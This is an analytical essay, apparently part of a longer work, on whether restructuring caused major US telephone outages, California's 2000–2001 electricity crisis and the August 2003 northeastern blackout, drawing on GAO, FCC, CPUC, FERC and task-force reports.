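AT&T's service failed again in September 1991, this time because a switching centre in Lower Manhattan lost power. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations*, the centre changed from the city's power to its own at 10 a.m., when warm weather was straining the public supply. Its diesel generators did not start, so it ran on a battery with about six hours of reserve. Staff missed the alarms and discovered the problem at 4:30 p.m., too late to stop the battery running out. Air traffic control depended on AT&T's lines, and GAO reports that airlines cancelled or delayed 1,174 flights carrying 85,000 passengers.

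Officials blamed cutthroat competition and reduced regulation. AT&T blamed its employees. It promised to test alarms at its most critical offices and finish replacing old power plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Tells FCC of Its Plan to Avoid Outages in Future*. Pressure to cut costs might have contributed to poor maintenance or training, but the account of that day contains no evidence that it did.

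William Davidson, a business professor at the University of Southern California, made the better-founded complaint that AT&T, MCI and Sprint were not required to carry one another's calls in an emergency, even though they had spent $25 billion on transmission systems with plenty of spare capacity. Analysts doubted that they would volunteer, because each company marketed itself as more reliable than the others. Competition had produced the extra routes that Rudigier hoped for in 1985, but the companies had not arranged to share them.

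The Bell System had also lost whole switching centres when it was a monopoly. A 2001 post on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, quotes the writer John Brooks on a February 1975 fire at a Manhattan switching centre that cut off 170,000 telephones. The company assembled a task force of 4,000 to restore them. Its size helped because it could bring in workers and equipment without negotiating with anyone.

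### Divestiture, software or fibre?

GAO surveyed telephone companies about outages in 1990 and 1991 that affected at least 10,000 customers for 15 minutes or more. The companies reported 1,006 such outages, which affected 69.3 million customers. One software failure in 1990, almost certainly AT&T's January crash, affected 21.7 million. Ten outages, each affecting at least half a million customers, accounted for more than half of the 69.3 million.

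Large outages seemed to be growing more common. Between April and September, GAO counted 24 outages in 1990, 43 in 1991 and 54 in 1992 that affected at least 50,000 customers for 30 minutes or more. But the 1990 and 1991 figures come from companies' answers to a GAO questionnaire, which may have been less complete than the compulsory reports used for 1992.

The technology changed rapidly just before the outages. Among local companies serving three-quarters of the country's lines, computers ran 26 percent of switching offices in 1980, and GAO expected the share to reach 94 percent by 1994. Local companies had half a million miles of fibre-optic cable in 1986 and more than 3 million by the end of 1990. More calls went through fewer switches and cables, so a single error or digging accident could cut off many more people. Cable cuts caused 157 outages in the survey, which lasted 6.7 hours on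 average.

Software failures affected 37 million customers in 1990 and 1991, more than all other causes combined. Excluding the largest outage, which affected 21.7 million, the number rose from 3.2 million in 1990 to 12.1 million in 1991. Hardware failures were more common but affected only 8 million customers.

In 1989 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, warned that trends in technology, economics and regulation were together making the network more vulnerable. The council's *Public Switched Networks in the Year 2000* noted that the break-up had coincided with the arrival of affordable fibre. Because the two happened together, their effects on reliability cannot be cleanly separated.

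Technology still looks like the more important cause. The large failures came six and seven years after the break-up, as computerised switching and signalling spread. The worst occurred within AT&T, which still made its own switches. But the regional companies had to install new switching equipment to give every long-distance carrier equal connections, so some of the new risk may have arrived earlier than it would have under the Bell System.

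### Reporting outages and learning from them

The FCC played little part in network reliability before 1990. In December 1991 it created the Network Reliability Council, whose members included the chief executives of most major telephone companies, along with equipment makers, large customers and state regulators. In February 1992 the FCC ordered companies to notify it within 90 minutes of any outage that affected at least 50,000 customers for 30 minutes or more, and to send a full report within 30 days. The rule took effect on 6 April, according to Albers's *Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team Technical Paper*. The council soon recommended lowering the threshold to 30,000 customers.

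Kuhn's figure of better than 99.999 percent availability comes from the first two years of these reports. Kuhn also sorted the outages by cause:

| Cause | Outages | Average length in minutes | Share of customer-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloads | 18 | 1,124 | 44% |
| Acts of nature | 32 | 828 | 18% |
| Errors by telephone company staff | 77 | 149 | 14% |
| Errors by other people, mostly cable cuts | 73 | 360 | 14% |
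| Hardware failures | 56 | 160 | 7% |
| Software failures | 44 | 119 | 2% |
| Vandalism | 3 | 456 | 1% |

Software's 2 percent share of downtime is surprisingly low after the outages of 1990 and 1991. This is partly because downtime is measured in customer-minutes and software failures were short. Based on Kuhn's averages and outage counts, software accounted for about 13 percent of the customers affected, compared with 53 percent in GAO's earlier survey, or 32 percent without the largest outage. Kuhn also classified some software trouble as staff errors, including mistyped data, mismatched versions and botched upgrades, which together caused another 7 percent of downtime. Even with those errors included, software had become a much smaller problem, although the lack of another failure like AT&T's in the two years Kuhn studied may have been luck.

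The 44 percent figure for overloads overstates the harm because it includes people who were not trying to call. Overloads happen when demand exceeds capacity, as it can after a disaster, but they don't interrupt calls already under way.

Kuhn explained the network's reliability with two ideas from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow called a system's interactions complex when one part can affect many others in ways that are hard to foresee. He called a system tightly coupled when its steps must happen in a fixed order with little time to spare, leaving people few chances to recover from a mistake. Complex, tightly coupled systems are especially prone to accidents.

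The telephone network is complex but loosely coupled, so a call from Boston to Denver can take many routes, and if one switch fails, others can carry the traffic. Operators watched the switches around the clock and could often fix a fault by restarting a machine or changing the routing. About half of the software in a switch was for finding and correcting errors.

Flexible routing adds complexity because switches must constantly exchange information about which routes are open. The crash of January 1990 arose from that exchange. Kuhn judged that the benefit of loose coupling probably outweighed the complexity.

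His argument is about engineering, and a monopoly can also build alternative routes. Burke notes that AT&T's own switches could choose among 14 routes for a call. Separate ownership adds some protection against outages when the owners also use different equipment and software, as the fact that Sprint's and MCI's networks kept working in 1990 suggests. It adds little when the owners buy the same product, as the DSC failures show.

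In 1997 NSTAC put availability at 99.9 percent, which allows almost nine hours of downtime a year. That is a hundred times the downtime Kuhn's figure allows, so the two figures cannot describe the same thing. The committee credited the variety of routes and carriers for the network's reliability and considered a long, widespread failure unlikely. During a power blackout across the western United States in July 1996, one carrier kept its network fully operational while 87 of its 1,475 switches ran on generators or batteries.

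But the industry had no common plan for recovering from a failure that spread across several companies. Network managers had relied on informal agreements and personal relationships, and the committee doubted that these would survive growing competition. This was a more precise version of the old warning about coordination, and it came from the industry itself 13 years after the break-up.

### After the industry merged again

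In 1997 SBC, the parent of Southwestern Bell, merged with Pacific Telesis, and Bell Atlantic merged with NYNEX. SBC later bought AT&T and took its name, and the new AT&T then acquired BellSouth, according to an FCC monitoring report. AT&T and Verizon, the successor to Bell Atlantic, together came to own six of the seven regional companies.

Outage figures from the merger years are mixed. The industry's Network Reliability Steering Committee found that 2003 had the fewest reported outages and the lowest combined severity up to then, but the typical outage was becoming more severe. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Drucker and Schatz reported in *Phone Outages Grow More Severe* that outages were also taking longer to repair. Hurricanes, cost-cutting, ageing equipment and concentration of traffic could each explain part of these trends, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

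The figures also left out a growing part of the industry, because the 1992 rule exempted cellular and satellite carriers (FCC 2004). The FCC's 2004 rules covered wireless companies but treated outage reports as confidential, so outsiders can no longer repeat Kuhn's analysis for the whole network.

Individual failures still become public. On 22 February 2024, AT&T's wireless company introduced a configuration error while changing its network, which then entered a protective mode that disconnected every device. FCC investigators found that the outage lasted at least 12 hours and blocked more than 92 million voice calls and more than 25,000 emergency calls to 911. They criticised AT&T for not following its own procedures for reviewing and testing changes. In January 2026, Verizon blamed a software problem for a wireless outage of about ten hours.

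The 2024 failure closely resembled the one in 1990. In both, an error during routine work on AT&T's network set off a safety feature that spread the damage nationwide, while rival networks kept running. Two outages are too few to show whether mergers have made such errors more common. But mergers do mean that a single error can now cut off more people, because each remaining company serves more of the country.

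## Did restructuring cause California's power crisis and its blackouts?

The way California restructured its electricity industry turned a hot, dry year into a financial collapse and months of power emergencies. Drought and a lack of new power plants would have strained any system. But the state's rules made utilities buy power at daily prices that a few sellers could push up, while most of their customers paid frozen rates. Once the utilities ran short of money, sellers had a reason to hold power back. The grid operator then had to cut customers off in winter and spring, when Californians normally use much less electricity than in summer.

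There is strong evidence that sellers pushed up prices. The evidence that they deliberately caused particular blackouts is weaker, because most of the idle capacity was at plants their owners had reported as out of service.

### How the market worked

Before 1998, three private utilities supplied electricity to most of the state: Pacific Gas and Electric in the north, Southern California Edison, and San Diego Gas & Electric. *The California Electricity Crisis* (Sweeney 2002) explains that their customers paid the cost of service plus a return on investment that state regulators considered fair. A utility paid this way gains little by leaving a needed plant idle.

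A 1996 state law replaced this system with markets that opened on 31 March 1998. They worked as follows:

1. The utilities sold most of their gas-fired plants. Five companies (Duke, Dynegy, Mirant, Reliant, and the partnership of AES and Williams) ended up with about 17,000 megawatts, or 38 percent of the capacity available to the grid.
2. The utilities had to buy and sell their power through a new exchange, which held auctions for the next day. The most expensive plant needed in an hour set the price for all the power sold in that hour.
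3. The California Independent System Operator (California ISO), which ran the grid, bought whatever was still missing. It took offers until 45 minutes before each hour.
4. The utilities resold the power to their customers at frozen rates. San Diego's freeze had ended by the summer of 2000, and bills there jumped.

According to Sweeney, one motive for this design was the fear that utilities might favour their own plants. The freeze was meant to protect consumers while the utilities recovered the cost of old investments. State regulators also steered the utilities away from long-term contracts, which would have fixed the price of much of their power in advance.

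The arrangement was profitable for the utilities while wholesale prices stayed between $25 and $40 per megawatt-hour, as they did until May 2000. Suppose the frozen rate left a utility $60 per megawatt-hour after paying for its wires. At a wholesale price of $300, it would lose $240 on each megawatt-hour, or $1.2 million an hour if it was buying 5,000 megawatts. The higher price would give its customers no reason to use less, because their rates would not change.

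### How one seller can raise the price

Withholding means keeping a working plant idle, or pricing its power too high to sell, in order to raise the price of other power. An invented example shows why this is profitable when supply is tight. Demand is 30,000 megawatts. A seller owns 3,000 megawatts of plants that cost $40 per megawatt-hour to run, and its rivals can supply 27,500 megawatts at $50 or less. The only other plants are old ones that cost $250 per megawatt-hour to run.

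| | Seller offers everything | Seller withholds 600 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Power on offer at $50 or less | 30,500 megawatts | 29,900 megawatts |
| Market price per megawatt-hour | $50 | $250 |
| Seller's output | 3,000 megawatts | 2,400 megawatts |
| Seller's profit per hour | $30,000 | $504,000 |
| Buyers' bill per hour | $1.5 million | $7.5 million |

The seller can profit from withholding power without any agreement with its rivals. But if the rivals had another 4,500 megawatts of cheap capacity, the seller could shut all its plants without changing the price, and it would only lose profit. Long-term contracts also remove the incentive to withhold. A seller that had already promised 2,400 megawatts at $50 would make $24,000 an hour by withholding the rest, less than it would make by running everything.

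Withholding can also cause a blackout. If the old plants in the example were out of service, the operator would be 100 megawatts short and would have to cut off customers.

As California's electricity market opened, Borenstein and Bushnell warned that producers acting separately could push prices above the competitive level. Their simulation found that prices could reach between 2 and 33 times that level, depending on the time of year. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's private utilities, summarised the simulation in its *Report on Wholesale Electric Generation Investigation* (2002).

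### From a dry summer to unpaid bills

Supply became tight in May 2000. FERC's *Supply and Demand Conditions*, part of a staff study from that autumn, reports that average demand on the California ISO's grid from May to August was 8 percent higher than in 1999. Hot weather across the West raised demand in neighbouring states too, and Northwestern dams had less water. California's net imports fell by as much as 3,000 megawatts, while outages at its own plants rose by as much as 2,900.

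Western power companies had also added only about 1,200 megawatts a year between 1991 and 1998, less than 1 percent of the region's capacity, although peak demand in California grew by an average of 3.9 percent a year from 1996 to 1998.

The California ISO tried to contain prices by lowering its cap from $750 to $500 in July and to $250 in August. FERC's staff noted that exports from California rose as the cap came down, because sellers could earn more elsewhere. FERC removed the firm cap in December, and prices reached $1,500 that month.

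Buyers and sellers had meanwhile begun avoiding the next-day market. Utilities said they left part of their demand for the California ISO's price-capped last-minute market because sellers offered too little power a day ahead or asked too much for it. Sellers disputed this. Whichever side started it, the ISO sometimes had to find as much as 12,000 megawatts at the last minute.

The utilities could not recover what they were paying for power, and suppliers began to doubt that the utilities would pay them. If a seller expects to collect only half of what it bills, a promise of $100 is worth $50 to it, which may not cover its fuel. Some suppliers therefore kept power off the market, the shortage grew, and higher prices pushed the utilities deeper into debt. The state's Department of Water Resources began buying power for the utilities in January 2001. Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy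 on 6 April.

### How large were the blackouts?

The California Public Utilities Commission counted 38 days between November 2000 and May 2001 on which the California ISO ordered power cuts. On 31 of those days, the cuts affected only large businesses that had accepted occasional interruptions in return for lower rates. On the other seven, the ISO also ordered rolling blackouts, which hit ordinary customers. About half of Pacific Gas and Electric's ordinary customers lost power at some point, compared with 15 percent of Southern California Edison's and 20 percent of San Diego Gas and Electric's.

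The CPUC published hourly figures for the size of the Northern blackouts, but only some figures for the Southern ones. Those were nearly equal to the Northern figures for the same hours, so the Southern column below assumes a near-even split between North and South in March.

| Date in 2001 | Hours | Northern California, megawatt-hours | Southern California, megawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | 3 | 1,500 | 0 |
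| 18 January | 3 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 21 January | 1 | 101 | 0 |
| 19 March | 6 | 1,936 | about 2,000 |
| 20 March | 6 | 1,092 | about 1,100 |
| 7 May | 2 | 298 | 302 |
| 8 May | 2 | 396 | 404 |
| Total | 23 | 7,323 | about 3,800 |

The blackouts in Northern and Southern California totalled about 11,100 megawatt-hours, probably equal to between 23 and 35 minutes of the whole grid's load. That is well under the 126 minutes without power that Americans averaged in 2024, excluding major events (a measure called SAIDI). The 35-minute figure relies on a FERC staff statement that the grid delivered about 165 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 18,800 megawatts. On that basis, the Northern blackouts alone equalled 23 minutes. But the 165 billion looks too low, because the same study gives an average load of 29,352 megawatts for the summer of 2000. Using the summer load lowers the figure for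 both regions to 23 minutes.

These totals assume that each blackout lasted the full hour, so they are too high if any were shorter. They also leave out a 100-megawatt blackout in the San Francisco Bay Area on 14 June 2000, which the CPUC attributed partly to local transmission limits. That blackout was California's first in living memory without a natural cause such as a storm.

The largest omission is the businesses on interruptible rates. On 13 November 2000 the operator cut their supply by 1,857 megawatts, almost twice as much as in the worst hour of rolling blackouts. In January it asked those in Pacific Gas and Electric's territory to shut down for 104 hours, although they had agreed to at most 100 hours a year. On 26 January CPUC suspended the penalties for refusing, which left the operator with less demand it could count on cutting before it had to black out homes.

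### Could the generators have prevented them?

For each hour, CPUC staff compared what the five companies' plants produced with what they could have produced, excluding reserves and any capacity the owners had reported as out of service. The staff concluded that by running everything available, the companies could have prevented all 16 hours of blackouts in the South and 15 of the 23 hours in the North.

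Counting hours overstates the Northern result. The spare power was mostly in the South, and in January Path 15, the main transmission link between the two halves of the state, had almost no room left. CPUC's figures show no January blackout that the five companies could have avoided. The seven hours of January blackouts account for almost half the energy lost in the North, while the 15 avoidable hours account for about 44 percent.

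The companies disputed the study, and CPUC staff checked their objections against plant inspections and the time needed to restart a plant. CPUC's *Supplement to the California Public Utilities Commission Staff's Wholesale Generator Investigation Report* (2003) lowered the share of hours judged avoidable to 14 of 16 in the South and 10 of 23 in the North.

Even the lower figures may be too high. In the original study, the staff wrote that Duke alone had enough unused power to prevent the 400-megawatt blackout of 8 May, with 916 megawatts idle in one hour and 1,055 in the next. Duke replied that the California ISO had ordered its plants to reduce output by up to 600 megawatts that day. The ISO confirmed that it had turned Duke's plants down during the blackouts and said it had good operating reasons. CPUC called that explanation incomplete but could not measure the effect.

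The generators' financial defence was that nobody could guarantee payment. Reliant said that for a time the state's buyer refused to guarantee purchases in the California ISO's markets. The CPUC answered that the companies had kept selling to the utilities as the utilities' finances worsened, and that from early December they could have added a premium for the risk. Both arguments have merit. A premium does little for a seller that expects not to be paid, but the state was buying power by the time of the March and May blackouts, so this defence was weaker then.

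Some of the conduct in the operator's logs is hard to defend. In November 2000 one company refused to start several units until it knew how it would be paid, and suggested that the operator reduce demand instead. The units stayed offline for more than two weeks. Between 18 January and 16 February 2001, during a continuous emergency of the highest grade, generators refused the operator's instructions 262 times for "economic considerations", although they had offered that power shortly before. From December to May the operator imposed $73 million in penalties for 879 failures to follow instructions.

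During statewide power cuts, the five companies left idle an average of about 940 megawatts that their plants could have produced, far less than the 5,900 megawatts that were unavailable because of reported outages. The CPUC accepted the outage reports for its calculations but found that the outage rate was well above the historical average.

The staff found some outages suspicious. In January 2001 a 432-megawatt unit at the Alamitos plant of AES and Williams stopped when an operator opened the wrong valve during a test, on a day when the California ISO had asked plants to restrict maintenance. The unit stayed off for about 16 days. But many breakdowns also have an innocent explanation. Generators had run their plants unusually hard in 2000, and FERC's staff found that owners had done much less planned maintenance that spring than the year before.

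FERC never confirmed the broadest accusation. Its staff wrote in March 2003 that new evidence suggested generators may have physically withheld power, and asked the companies for data. According to Electricity Forum's *FERC clears companies of intentional outages*, the staff accepted Duke's explanations for its outages that August and cleared about 100 other companies, but continued to investigate the other large generators. Reliant had paid $13.8 million in January to settle a case over two days of physical withholding.

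### How much of the price was manipulation?

Economists have measured market power, a seller's ability to raise prices above the competitive level, by comparing the market price in each hour with the estimated running cost of the most expensive plant needed. That cost includes fuel and pollution permits. Using this method, Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak attributed nearly 60 percent of the price increase in the summer of 2000 to market power. Paul Joskow and Edward Kahn also found prices above competitive levels, and identified plants that stood idle even though the market price would have covered their costs.

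Scott Harvey and William Hogan challenged the assumptions behind Joskow and Kahn's results, arguing that nobody could rule withholding in or out without examining the reason for every outage. In its summary of the dispute, the California Public Utilities Commission noted that Harvey's consulting clients included three of the generators, and that Harvey and Hogan offered no alternative estimate. Their objection matters more for the idle plants than for the high prices, because a seller can also exercise market power by asking too much for the power it supplies. A study by the California ISO's market analyst found that large generators bid above their costs 60 percent of the time between May and November 2000.

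The cost estimates also depended on published prices for natural gas, which traders had distorted. FERC's final investigation found that companies had reported false data and made sham trades to influence those prices. If generators were paying less for gas than the published prices, the economists underestimated the generators' profits.

Enron, a Texas energy trader, owned none of the five fleets but submitted false information about its power deliveries. It made $1.6 billion in profits in the western states from 1997 to 2003, according to FERC's trial staff. Settlements over the crisis had reached $4.3 billion by April 2005.

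The regulators disagreed about how much weight to give these abuses. FERC's staff blamed the summer's prices mostly on tight supply and bad market rules, while CPUC's staff replied in November 2000 that FERC had neglected market power. Each agency had a reason to prefer its own account, since FERC had approved the market and CPUC had supervised the utilities. In *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), FERC's staff came closer to combining the two explanations. They found significant manipulation but concluded that it would have failed without the shortage, the flawed design and the inconsistent rules. The invented seller in the table likewise can raise the price only when its rivals have little to spare.

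### Would a monopoly have kept the lights on?

A monopoly would have faced the same heat, drought and transmission bottleneck on Path 15. It would probably also have been short of power plants, since the West built few in the 1990s, while integrated utilities still dominated the region. However, uncertainty about the coming reform may have discouraged some construction.

Under the old system, utilities would have kept the 17,000 megawatts of plants and run them at cost, with no auction price to raise. They would still have paid extreme prices for imports, but California had imported only about a fifth of its electricity in 1998. Regulators might have been slow to let them recover that cost, as they were in 2000, but the losses would have been far smaller. Without a payment crisis, suppliers would have had less reason to avoid selling to California.

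The old system would therefore almost certainly have avoided the financial collapse and probably many of the service cuts, though perhaps not the January blackouts in the North. Los Angeles provides some support for this. Its city-owned utility kept its power plants, stayed out of the new markets, and had no rolling blackouts. But Los Angeles also had spare capacity, which the rest of the state lacked.

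The price increases spread beyond California, the state that had restructured, to integrated utilities elsewhere in the West. FERC's *Addressing the 2000–2001 Western Energy Crisis* (2005) reports that utilities in Nevada and Washington went to FERC to contest expensive contracts they had signed.

No other restructured state had a comparable crisis. FERC's chronology calls other states' markets more successful, though FERC was judging a policy it had promoted. Those states did not depend on western hydropower, and their utilities generally relied less on daily power purchases because they kept some plants or signed supply contracts when they sold them. Frozen retail rates were common elsewhere too, but they became ruinous in California because its utilities had almost no protection against rising wholesale prices.

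### What ended the crisis

FERC ended the requirement to use the exchange on 15 December 2000, too late to save the utilities' finances. On 19 June 2001 it ordered generators to offer all their available power and limited prices to about $92 per megawatt-hour. The CPUC credits this order with ending the crisis, and notes that blackouts and interruptions nearly ceased that summer, even though demand is highest in summer.

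The order does not fully explain the improvement, since the last rolling blackout had come six weeks earlier, on 8 May. Californians responded to appeals to save electricity. The Department of Water Resources, which state law allowed to recover its costs, had replaced buyers that could not pay. It also signed long-term contracts, which Sweeney criticises as a heavy burden on the state for years to come. The California ISO reported that the contracts had reduced how much power it had to find at the last minute.

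FERC says prices never reached the limits set in June. The limits may have made withholding pointless, or supply may have already recovered enough to lower prices. In July 2002 FERC extended the requirement that generators offer their power but raised the cap to $250, over CPUC's objections.

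## Did restructuring cause the blackout of August 2003?

On 14 August 2003 a failure in northern Ohio blacked out much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Restructuring did not directly cause it. FirstEnergy, a utility that owned both power plants and lines, let trees grow into its lines, lost track of the condition of its grid, and did not cut off some of its customers while that could still have protected everyone else. Restructuring may have weakened a second safeguard, because the regional system operator had unfinished tools and little authority over FirstEnergy. It is harder to establish whether competition had also weakened the grid by discouraging spending on it.

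### How the blackout spread

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the blackout hit an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, in eight states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost to the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

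The day was hot but not unusual. Demand in FirstEnergy's Ohio territory peaked at 12,165 megawatts, below the record of 13,299. Grid operators must keep the system able to survive the loss of any one line or plant, and after such a loss they have 30 minutes to make it ready for the next. Just before 15:05 the grid around Cleveland still met that rule. Simulations showed that it could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures.

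FirstEnergy's control room had already lost its alarms at 14:14, when the alarm software stopped without alerting the operators. The computer running the software failed at 14:41, and the backup failed at 14:54. Computer staff restarted the first machine by 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working again.

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which monitored reliability across the region, also had problems. Its program for estimating the state of the grid gave a bad result at 12:15. An analyst corrected the error but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on before going to lunch. When MISO restarted the program, it failed again because it had no record that a line in southern Ohio, in the area of another system operator, PJM, had gone out of service. MISO did not have its tools fully working until 16:04.

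Three high-voltage lines that fed the Cleveland area then failed within 36 minutes. The first touched a tree at 15:05 and switched itself off. It was carrying only 44 percent of its rated load, too little to make it sag much, so the tree had grown too tall. The second hit a tree at 15:32, in sight of a crew that was clearing trees along the same line. The third had touched a tree and recovered more than once that afternoon before it shut off for good at 15:41. Each time, the lost line's power shifted instantly to the lines that remained.

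FirstEnergy's operators learned of the trouble mainly by telephone. American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, called at 14:32 to ask about the third line's first failure, but the operators had seen no alarm and dismissed the report. At 15:42 one of them told the computer staff, "we've got something seriously sick". Four minutes later, staff at the Perry nuclear plant warned for the third time that the plant was having trouble and might soon shut down.

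By then the smaller lines beneath the main ones were overheating and sagging. Sixteen of them eventually failed, cutting off about 600 megawatts of demand in and around Akron. At 16:05:57 another major line, Sammis–Star, switched off, although no tree had touched it. Its protective relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a short circuit, had responded to heavy current and low voltage as if there were one.

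The task force concluded that the failure could have been contained until that moment. Cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about 22 percent of the area's total, would have kept Sammis–Star in service. FirstEnergy had no equipment to do this automatically and did not try to do it manually.

After Sammis–Star failed, operators could no longer stop the collapse. Power surged through Michigan, then the other way around Lake Erie through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario, and relays kept disconnecting lines that had no fault. The Northeast separated from the rest of the eastern grid with too few power plants to meet its demand. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 plants had shut down. The dense high-voltage networks of PJM and AEP absorbed the swings and kept the blackout from spreading further south and west.

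### The rules they broke

NERC, at that time a voluntary council that could not fine anyone, identified seven violations of its operating policies.

| Organisation | Violation |
|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | Did not return the grid to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line |
| FirstEnergy | Did not warn its neighbours of an emergency |
| FirstEnergy | Did not use its software for predicting the effect of the next failure |
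| FirstEnergy | Had monitoring equipment that did not alert operators to important changes |
| MISO | Did not notify other regional coordinators of potential problems |
| MISO | Used out-of-date data to supervise the grid |
| MISO and PJM | Had no joint procedure for trouble near their shared boundary |

None of the seven violations concerned trees, because NERC had no standard for trimming them. FirstEnergy cleared trees on a five-year cycle, which was normal in the industry. In a study for the investigation, a consultant concluded that the industry's normal practice needed significant improvement.

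Vague rules also let FirstEnergy choose its own safety margin for voltage, which can collapse uncontrollably if it falls too low. The company accepted voltages as low as 90 percent of normal on its main lines, while most of its neighbours set the limit at 95 percent. Its predecessor, Ohio Edison, had used 95 percent in its filings for 1994 to 1997. The change came as the industry was opening to competition, which fits the suspicion that competitive pressure reduced safety margins, but we cannot infer the company's motive from the timing.

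The task force thought that clear, compulsory standards might have prevented the blackout from starting. Its first recommendation was to make NERC's standards enforceable by law, and Congress did so in 2005.

### Blackouts under the monopolies

The monopoly era had large blackouts too. The task force reviewed seven earlier disturbances, including these three:

| Date | Area | People affected | Demand lost, megawatts | Longest outage |
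|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1965 | Northeast and Ontario | 30 million | over 20,000 | 13 hours |
| 13 July 1977 | New York City | 9 million | 6,000 | 26 hours |
| 10 August 1996 | Western states and parts of Canada and Mexico | 7.5 million | over 28,000 | 9 hours |

The 1965 blackout began at a power plant in Ontario that sent electricity towards Toronto over five lines. A backup relay disconnected one of them because its load had passed 375 megawatts, and the operators did not know the relay was set to that limit. The other four lines took on the extra power and failed one after another within 2.5 seconds. The power swings that followed blacked out most of New York and southern New England. The industry responded by forming NERC in 1968.

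In 1977 lightning struck two lines that supplied Consolidated Edison, New York City's utility. A second strike 18 minutes later cut more of its outside connections. Another line sagged into a tree, and the remaining connections failed or overloaded over the next half hour while dispatchers tried to keep the system running. The city's own plants could not meet its demand, and the system collapsed.

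NERC's voluntary rules may have helped in the Northeast, which had no cascade of comparable size between 1977 and 2003. The West did worse, with a blackout in December 1982 that affected more than 5 million people after high winds brought down a transmission tower.

The blackout of August 1996 looks most like the one in 2003. In the hour after the first two lines in the Northwest sagged into untrimmed trees, operators did not realise that the grid was no longer secure. Congress had begun opening the wholesale market by then, but California's new market was still almost two years away. On 3 July 1996, an operator in Idaho had faced falling voltage much like the conditions that caused a large blackout the day before. The operator cut off some customers by hand, and the disturbance spread no further. FirstEnergy's staff could have done the same in 2003, but they did not understand their situation.

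Monopoly utilities had therefore suffered every important failure that occurred in Ohio: poorly set relays, lines touching trees, and operators who misjudged the state of the grid. This disproves the strongest claim for monopoly, that integrated utilities would have prevented such failures. Restructuring may still have made them more likely.

### Ten papers instead of a study

The task force concluded that restructuring was not a cause. Its members included the chairman of FERC, which had promoted competition, so the conclusion needs checking against the technical evidence. The task force also admitted that it could not study the effects of competition thoroughly and recommended an independent study.

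The two governments answered in *The Relationship between Competitive Power Markets and Grid Reliability* (2006), a report by the U.S. Department of Energy and Natural Resources Canada. The departments invited ten papers from industry leaders and technical experts, held workshops in Washington and Toronto, and collected public comments. They did not commission anyone to measure whether reliability had changed.

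The harshest critics, Jack Casazza, Frank Delea and George Loehr of the group Power Engineers Supporting Truth, called deregulation and restructuring the "ultimate root cause" of the blackout. They said that companies that had once coordinated now competed, cut spending and staff, and replaced managers who understood the grid with managers who did not. They also said that having more companies and more regulations complicated every operating decision.

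Critics of restructuring also blamed the growing trade in electricity, which sent power over longer distances than the grid's designers had planned for. Private utilities bought 17.8 percent of their energy from others in 1989 and 37.3 percent in 2002. The task force tested the critics' claim using records of the transactions in progress that afternoon. It found that only 10 percent of the load on the lines around Cleveland and Akron came from power that FirstEnergy was neither buying nor selling. After the third line failed, cancelling all those transactions would have lowered the load on Sammis–Star by 59 megawatts, or 4 percent.

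Trade between other companies therefore did not start the blackout. It did affect which way the collapse spread and how quickly, because large amounts of power were crossing Ohio towards Michigan and Ontario when the lines failed. Long-distance trade was also older than restructuring. Eastern utilities bought large amounts of power from Midwestern coal plants after the oil embargo of the 1970s.

José Delgado, of the American Transmission Company, argued that the move to competition had left the industry confused about who was responsible for reliability. Events in Ohio support this argument. MISO coordinated 37 separate control areas, each balancing its own supply and demand, and FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO full authority over it. The task force said that MISO should have issued orders anyway. MISO and PJM had to telephone each other to find out which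 lines were working. At 15:35 AEP asked PJM to arrange cuts in electricity trade to relieve the third line. Neither knew that the second line had failed three minutes earlier.

Some of this confusion would have existed without restructuring. About 200 integrated utilities ran the American power industry before restructuring, so FirstEnergy and AEP would still have had to coordinate across a border. The decisive mistakes also happened inside FirstEnergy, which owned the lines, employed the operators and had the authority to cut off customers. Clearer regional responsibility would have created another chance to prevent the blackout after FirstEnergy failed, and MISO might have used it if its tools had worked.

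Phillip Harris, the head of PJM, replied that the causes of the 2003 blackout had also caused large blackouts long before wholesale competition began in 1992. The blackouts of 1965 and 1977 support his claim. However, PJM ran a competitive market and shared responsibility for one of the seven violations. Competition could also have made the old causes more common, so their presence in 1965 does not prove that it was harmless.

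David Nevius and Ellen Vancko of NERC wrote that operators could run the grid reliably under any demands if everyone followed NERC's rules. This is probably true, but the rules were voluntary in 2003, and competition might have weakened companies' willingness to follow them. Robert Thomas of Cornell University explained that this could happen because reliability is partly a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. If FirstEnergy had spent more on clearing trees, much of the benefit would have gone to people in New York and Ontario who were not its customers.

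In a paper in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Issue Paper Synopses*, John Wilson of the Ontario Electricity Coalition blamed deregulation for cost-cutting and poor coordination. He asked for a detailed study of deregulation's effects on reliability, independent of both government and the energy industry, much as the task force had recommended.

### Was the grid getting weaker?

Casazza and Loehr warned about reliability before the blackout. *Electric Utility Restructuring*, a Congressional Research Service report by Abel, Parker and Stitt (2005), cites articles by Loehr (1998) and Casazza (2001). Abel and colleagues agreed with the critics that reliability "appears to be degrading". They reasoned that engineers had designed the grid for integrated utilities with only modest connections between them, while a competitive market needed strong connections everywhere.

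Abel and colleagues published their report eighteen months after the blackout and did not use outage figures to reach this conclusion. They listed the changes restructuring brought and treated each one that added uncertainty as a loss of reliability. This is a reasonable way to find risks, but it cannot show whether those risks led to more blackouts.

The task force shared some of their concern. It noted that utilities had become less willing to invest in transmission that brought in no extra revenue, and that companies with less experience were now making transactions on the grid. Peak demand grew by 26 percent between 1986 and 2002, while transmission capacity hardly grew except to connect new power plants. The task force expected large blackouts to become more frequent if nothing else changed.

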